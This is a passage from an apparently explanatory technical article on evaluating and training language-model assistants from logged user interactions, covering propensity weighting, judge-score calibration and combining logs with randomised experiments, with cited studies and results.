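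Changing the random seed does not change the policy, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100% of the log. It was 26% because the probabilities the hosting service calculated afterwards were unreliable. The effective sample size for the other three policies was between 0.4% and 0.7%.

Smoothing the weights raised these figures to between 82% and 95%, but the resulting estimates ranked two policies correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Smoothing stops a few records from dominating, but it can't supply responses that the log lacks, and only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were typical of what the three policies would write.

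### Logs without randomness

Weighting is impossible under *deterministic logging*, in which the system always sends its most probable response. That response has a propensity of 1 and every other response has a propensity of 0, so the log contains no evidence about the alternatives.

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, studied the problem in machine translation, where commercial systems usually showed only the highest-scoring translation. The simplest training objective multiplies each logged translation's reward by its probability under the new system and adds up the results. But if one translation has a reward of 0.9 and another 0.2, making both more likely raises the total, even though the second translation is poor.

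Lawrence and colleagues therefore divided by the total probability of the logged translations, so that the system gains only by shifting probability from worse translations to better ones. They also added predicted rewards for translations the old system had never shown. Together, these changes improved translation by up to two points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The feedback came from the reference translations rather than users.

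The researchers suspect that variety in the source sentences makes up for the lack of variety in the translations. By the same reasoning, logs from an assistant that always asks what "bank" means but never asks about "football" might still provide evidence about clarifying questions. This assumes that users react similarly in the two cases, which can't be checked from the log.

A safer solution is to randomise some responses while the log is being made. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which probabilities to use. If the developer knows neither which policies they will want to evaluate nor which responses are likely to succeed, choosing every option equally often gives the best protection against large errors. If they know both, the best propensity for weighting a yes-or-no outcome is proportional to

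$$\pi(a \mid s)\sqrt{\mu(s,a)}$$

where *μ(s,a)* is the response's probability of success. This concentrates the log on responses that the new policy would send, especially those likely to succeed. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a log that concentrated on promising items gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 records from an evenly randomised log.

In the football example, answering and asking equally often would raise the effective sample size for always asking from 62 to 500, but it would reduce the number of satisfied users from 728 to 680. Douglas and colleagues suggest compromises in which the system usually chooses the response with the best predicted result but sometimes chooses one of the others.

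### Using coarse actions instead of texts

Another way to avoid extreme weights is to group responses into a few actions, such as "answer" and "ask". Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this for an AI health coach. They recorded only which tool the coach used, if any, and whether its response was concise or detailed. The four tool options and two styles gave eight possible actions.

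Seven students rated 280 of the coach's responses. The researchers didn't have the original propensities, so they trained classifiers to estimate them. The estimates for tool choice were off by an average of about 16 percentage points. The researchers then compared a policy that always uses a tool with one that never does.

Always using a tool scored higher on a combined measure of satisfaction, tool success and engagement (0.304 against 0.044), but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. The result also depends on how the measure weights its parts. Always using a tool scored slightly lower on estimated satisfaction alone and on the unweighted sum of tool success and engagement.

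The average also hid large differences between users. Always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.44 standard deviations among people with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, and raised it by 0.53 among people with high literacy but low confidence. With seven participants in four groups, each figure reflects only about two people, so these differences may not hold for anyone else. Still, they show why a developer should check subgroups before adopting a policy that looks better on average. Ozolcer and Bae evaluated each turn separately and don't claim to estimate the effect on a whole conversation.

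Coarse actions also make the estimate harder to apply. "Use a tool" covers both useful searches and failed ones, so the estimate applies only to tool use as the old coach practised it. A new model that searches differently may get different results.

Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, address this problem by continuing to use the old system to write the text. Their method, PolicyLift, has three steps:

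1. Learn to sort the logged texts into a small number of groups. The groups should help to predict users' reactions, and each should occur in a wide range of states.
2. Predict which group will get the best reaction in each state, considering only groups that the old system produces often enough there.
3. In a new state, sample responses from the old system until one belongs to the chosen group, then send it.

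The responses within each group then appear in the same proportions as in the log, so the group's average reaction still applies. If the old system asks a question 5% of the time, finding one takes 20 attempts on average. If it never asks questions, PolicyLift can't produce one.

The researchers prove that any real improvement in the choice of groups also improves the texts that users receive. But the developer still has to estimate which choice is an improvement, and hidden confounding can make that estimate wrong.

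On a test of personalised film descriptions, PolicyLift raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. The reward came from a simulator trained on real users' responses. On a headline-writing test with an artificial reward, the improvement was 0.048, but sorting headlines into random groups achieved 0.040, a difference within the margin of error. The headline result is therefore weak evidence that the learned groups captured useful strategies. PolicyLift also can't choose the better of two responses in the same group, such as a clear question and a confusing one.

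### Training on one text and one outcome

A developer can also use weighting to train a model directly. In Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, each record contains a single text and one reader's numerical reaction to it. Their method, *causal preference optimization* (CPO), trains a model *f* to maximise

$$\hat V_{\text{CPO}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,Y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P_f(x_i)}{P_R(x_i)}$$

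Here $P_f(x)$ is the probability that the model writes text *x*, and $P_R(x)$ is the probability that the experiment assigned that text to a reader. This is inverse propensity weighting without a conversation state.

CPO requires data in which texts were randomly assigned to readers. Reddit upvotes don't meet this requirement because people choose what to read, and those who seek out hateful posts may also be more likely to approve of them. Randomly assigning texts to annotators removes this source of confounding.

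The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds a model $\hat g$ that predicts readers' reactions. It applies this model to *m* new texts $\tilde x_j$ from a fixed language model $f_0$:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR-CPO}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(Y_i-\hat g(x_i)\big) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\hat g(\tilde x_j), \qquad v_j = \frac{P_f(\tilde x_j)}{P_{f_0}(\tilde x_j)}$$

The prediction model can learn from confounded data such as upvotes, because the randomised records correct its errors.

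Lin and colleagues tested both versions with Llama 2 7B and used GPT-4 to judge the results. DR-CPO did better than training on predictions alone at writing less hateful comments. Plain CPO did better at writing persuasive texts about the Hong Kong protests, where readers' reactions were hard to predict. When they reversed all the outcomes used to train the prediction model, DR-CPO held up, but training on predictions alone became significantly worse.

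But the judgements were noisy. On the Hong Kong texts, agreement between people (Fleiss's kappa) was only 0.17, and agreement between GPT-4 and people was 0.22.

The experiments also depart from the theory. The researchers knew the assignment probabilities but used estimates from a fine-tuned language model because these worked better in practice. This loses the guarantee that known probabilities provide. Overlap is also a problem, because a language model can write almost anything, while a fixed collection gives every text outside it a probability of zero. The researchers expect this to matter little once they have trained the model on similar texts, but weighting failed in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which is a reason for doubt. To use CPO for follow-up responses, a developer would also have to assign the responses at random within each conversation state.

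### Writing new responses and calibrating a judge

Off-policy evaluation developed for settings such as medicine, where trying a new policy can be dangerous. A new language model can safely write responses that no user will see, so the missing part is the judgement. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend the following procedure instead of weighting the log:

1. Have the new policy respond to a set of recorded states.
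2. Have a cheap judge model score every response.
3. Have people score a small random sample.
4. Use that sample to learn how judge scores translate into human scores. The conversion can also take response length into account.
5. Average the converted scores, then add the average error on the human-scored sample.
6. Before using the same conversion for another policy, check it against human scores for 50 to 200 of that policy's responses.

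If $S_i$ is the judge's score, $f$ the conversion and *L* the human-scored sample, step 5 is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(S_i) + \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L}\big(Y_i - f(S_i)\big)$$

For example, if the converted scores average 0.72 but people rate the sample 0.04 lower than predicted, the estimate is 0.68. The predictions compared with people's ratings come from conversions that did not use the same examples, because reusing them could hide errors. Like the doubly robust estimator, this method uses observed outcomes to correct a model's predictions, but it needs no propensities.

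The experiment used GPT-5's scores in place of human scores and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The table shows how often each method put two of the five policies in the right order, averaged over sample sizes.

| Method | Correct order |
|---|---|
| Logged responses, ordinary weights | 38.3% |
| Logged responses, smoothed weights | 47.1% |
| New responses, raw judge scores | 90.9% |
| New responses, converted scores | 91.8% |
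| New responses, converted scores with length | 94.4% |

Most of the improvement came from writing new responses. Converting the scores mattered more for estimating how good each policy was. The 95% confidence intervals based on raw scores never contained the true value, while those based on converted scores contained it about 95% of the time. A doubly robust estimate that also used the logged responses did no better, with intervals that contained the true value 94.1% of the time. Scoring 5% of the responses with GPT-5 cost about $4, compared with $55 for all of them.

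The check in step 6 found one serious failure, in which the conversion overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate coding test, it overrated GPT-4o-mini by 0.065 when that model judged its own work. The human-scored sample must also resemble the rest of the data. When the researchers deliberately gave it 30% successes instead of about 51%, the estimates were too low by 0.14.

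A policy can pass the check because the judge's errors cancel out. If the judge overrates direct answers and underrates clarifying questions by the same amount, the average score for a policy that uses both equally may be right, but a comparison between answers and questions will be wrong. A developer who wants to know when a model should ask a clarifying question therefore needs to check the scores for questions and answers separately.

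GPT-5 supplied all the scores in the experiment, so the results do not show how well the method works with human scores. Even with human scores, the method would estimate annotators' judgements rather than users' reactions.

### Combining logs with a randomised experiment

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, consider a service where users choose between several models. The people who choose a model may also be those who like its style, so comparing average ratings would be misleading. They combine three sources:

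- **A large log** contains the ratings of users who chose their own model.
- **A small experiment** assigns models at random and records ratings.
- **A simulator** reruns each model on saved requests, so the developer can see what it would have written. It simulates the assistant's responses, not the users.

The experiment shows how users rate a given response to a given request. If *r(s,y)* is the average rating of response *y* in state *s*, the value of model *a* in that state is

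$$q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_a(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r(s,y)\big]$$

where $p_a$ is the simulator's distribution of responses from that model. The researchers prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to identify this value. The log can make the estimate more precise, but it can't replace the randomisation.

The proof assumes that the simulator reproduces what the deployed model would have written, and that the experiment covers the same kinds of requests and responses. It also assumes that nothing hidden about the user affects the response once we know the request and the model. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict the method to single exchanges because this last assumption usually fails over several turns. In principle, a developer could treat the whole transcript as the request and evaluate only the next response, but the paper doesn't test this.

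The researchers tested several ways of using the log, with 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles as data. A language model had scored the summaries, and the researchers sampled from these scores to create the log and the experiment. The table shows regret, which is how far the recommended model's score fell below the best available on average.

| Logged records | Experimental records | Experiment only | Best method using the log |
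|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log seems to help when there are only 20 experimental records, but not when there are 200. Even the benefit with 20 records is uncertain. The "experiment only" method does not use the log, so its regret should not depend on the log's size, yet its regret differs by 0.0030 between the two rows with 20 experimental records, which is about as much as the log appears to help.

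The log was also less misleading than a log might be in practice. A method that used only the confounded log had a regret of 0.0123 to 0.0128, close to the best results. In a second test, on fixes for software bugs, the best method depended on what the reward measured. Using the log to learn general features of the fixes helped when the reward mainly measured how small and focused the change was, but not when it mainly measured whether the bug was gone.

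### From an average to a preference pair

All these methods estimate averages over states or users. In the opening example, asking satisfies an estimated 50% of users with ambiguous requests and answering satisfies 30%. A developer could therefore create a preference pair for each ambiguous request and mark the question as chosen. But the averages don't reveal how many individual users would have preferred the question. Two very different groups of users would produce the same figures:

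| Satisfied by | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses | 30% | 0% |
| Only the question | 20% | 50% |
| Only the answer | 0% | 30% |
| Neither | 50% | 20% |

Asking never leaves a user worse off in Group A, but it leaves 30% of users worse off in Group B, because only the answer would have satisfied them. With a larger log, we could estimate the 50% and the 30% more precisely, but we still couldn't distinguish the groups, because each user reacts to only one response.

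The difference also affects what a reward model should learn. Among users in Group B who are satisfied by only one response, 62.5% prefer the question, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score difference of about 0.5. In Group A, all such users prefer the question, and no finite score difference is large enough to produce a 100% preference. Marking the question as chosen in every pair treats both groups like Group A.

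The label can also be wrong for particular states, because the average covers all 200 ambiguous requests. Some users may have mentioned the Super Bowl earlier, so the assistant doesn't need to ask which kind of football they mean. If the log has enough of those states, a developer can estimate their average separately. Otherwise, someone has to read the conversation and compare the two responses.
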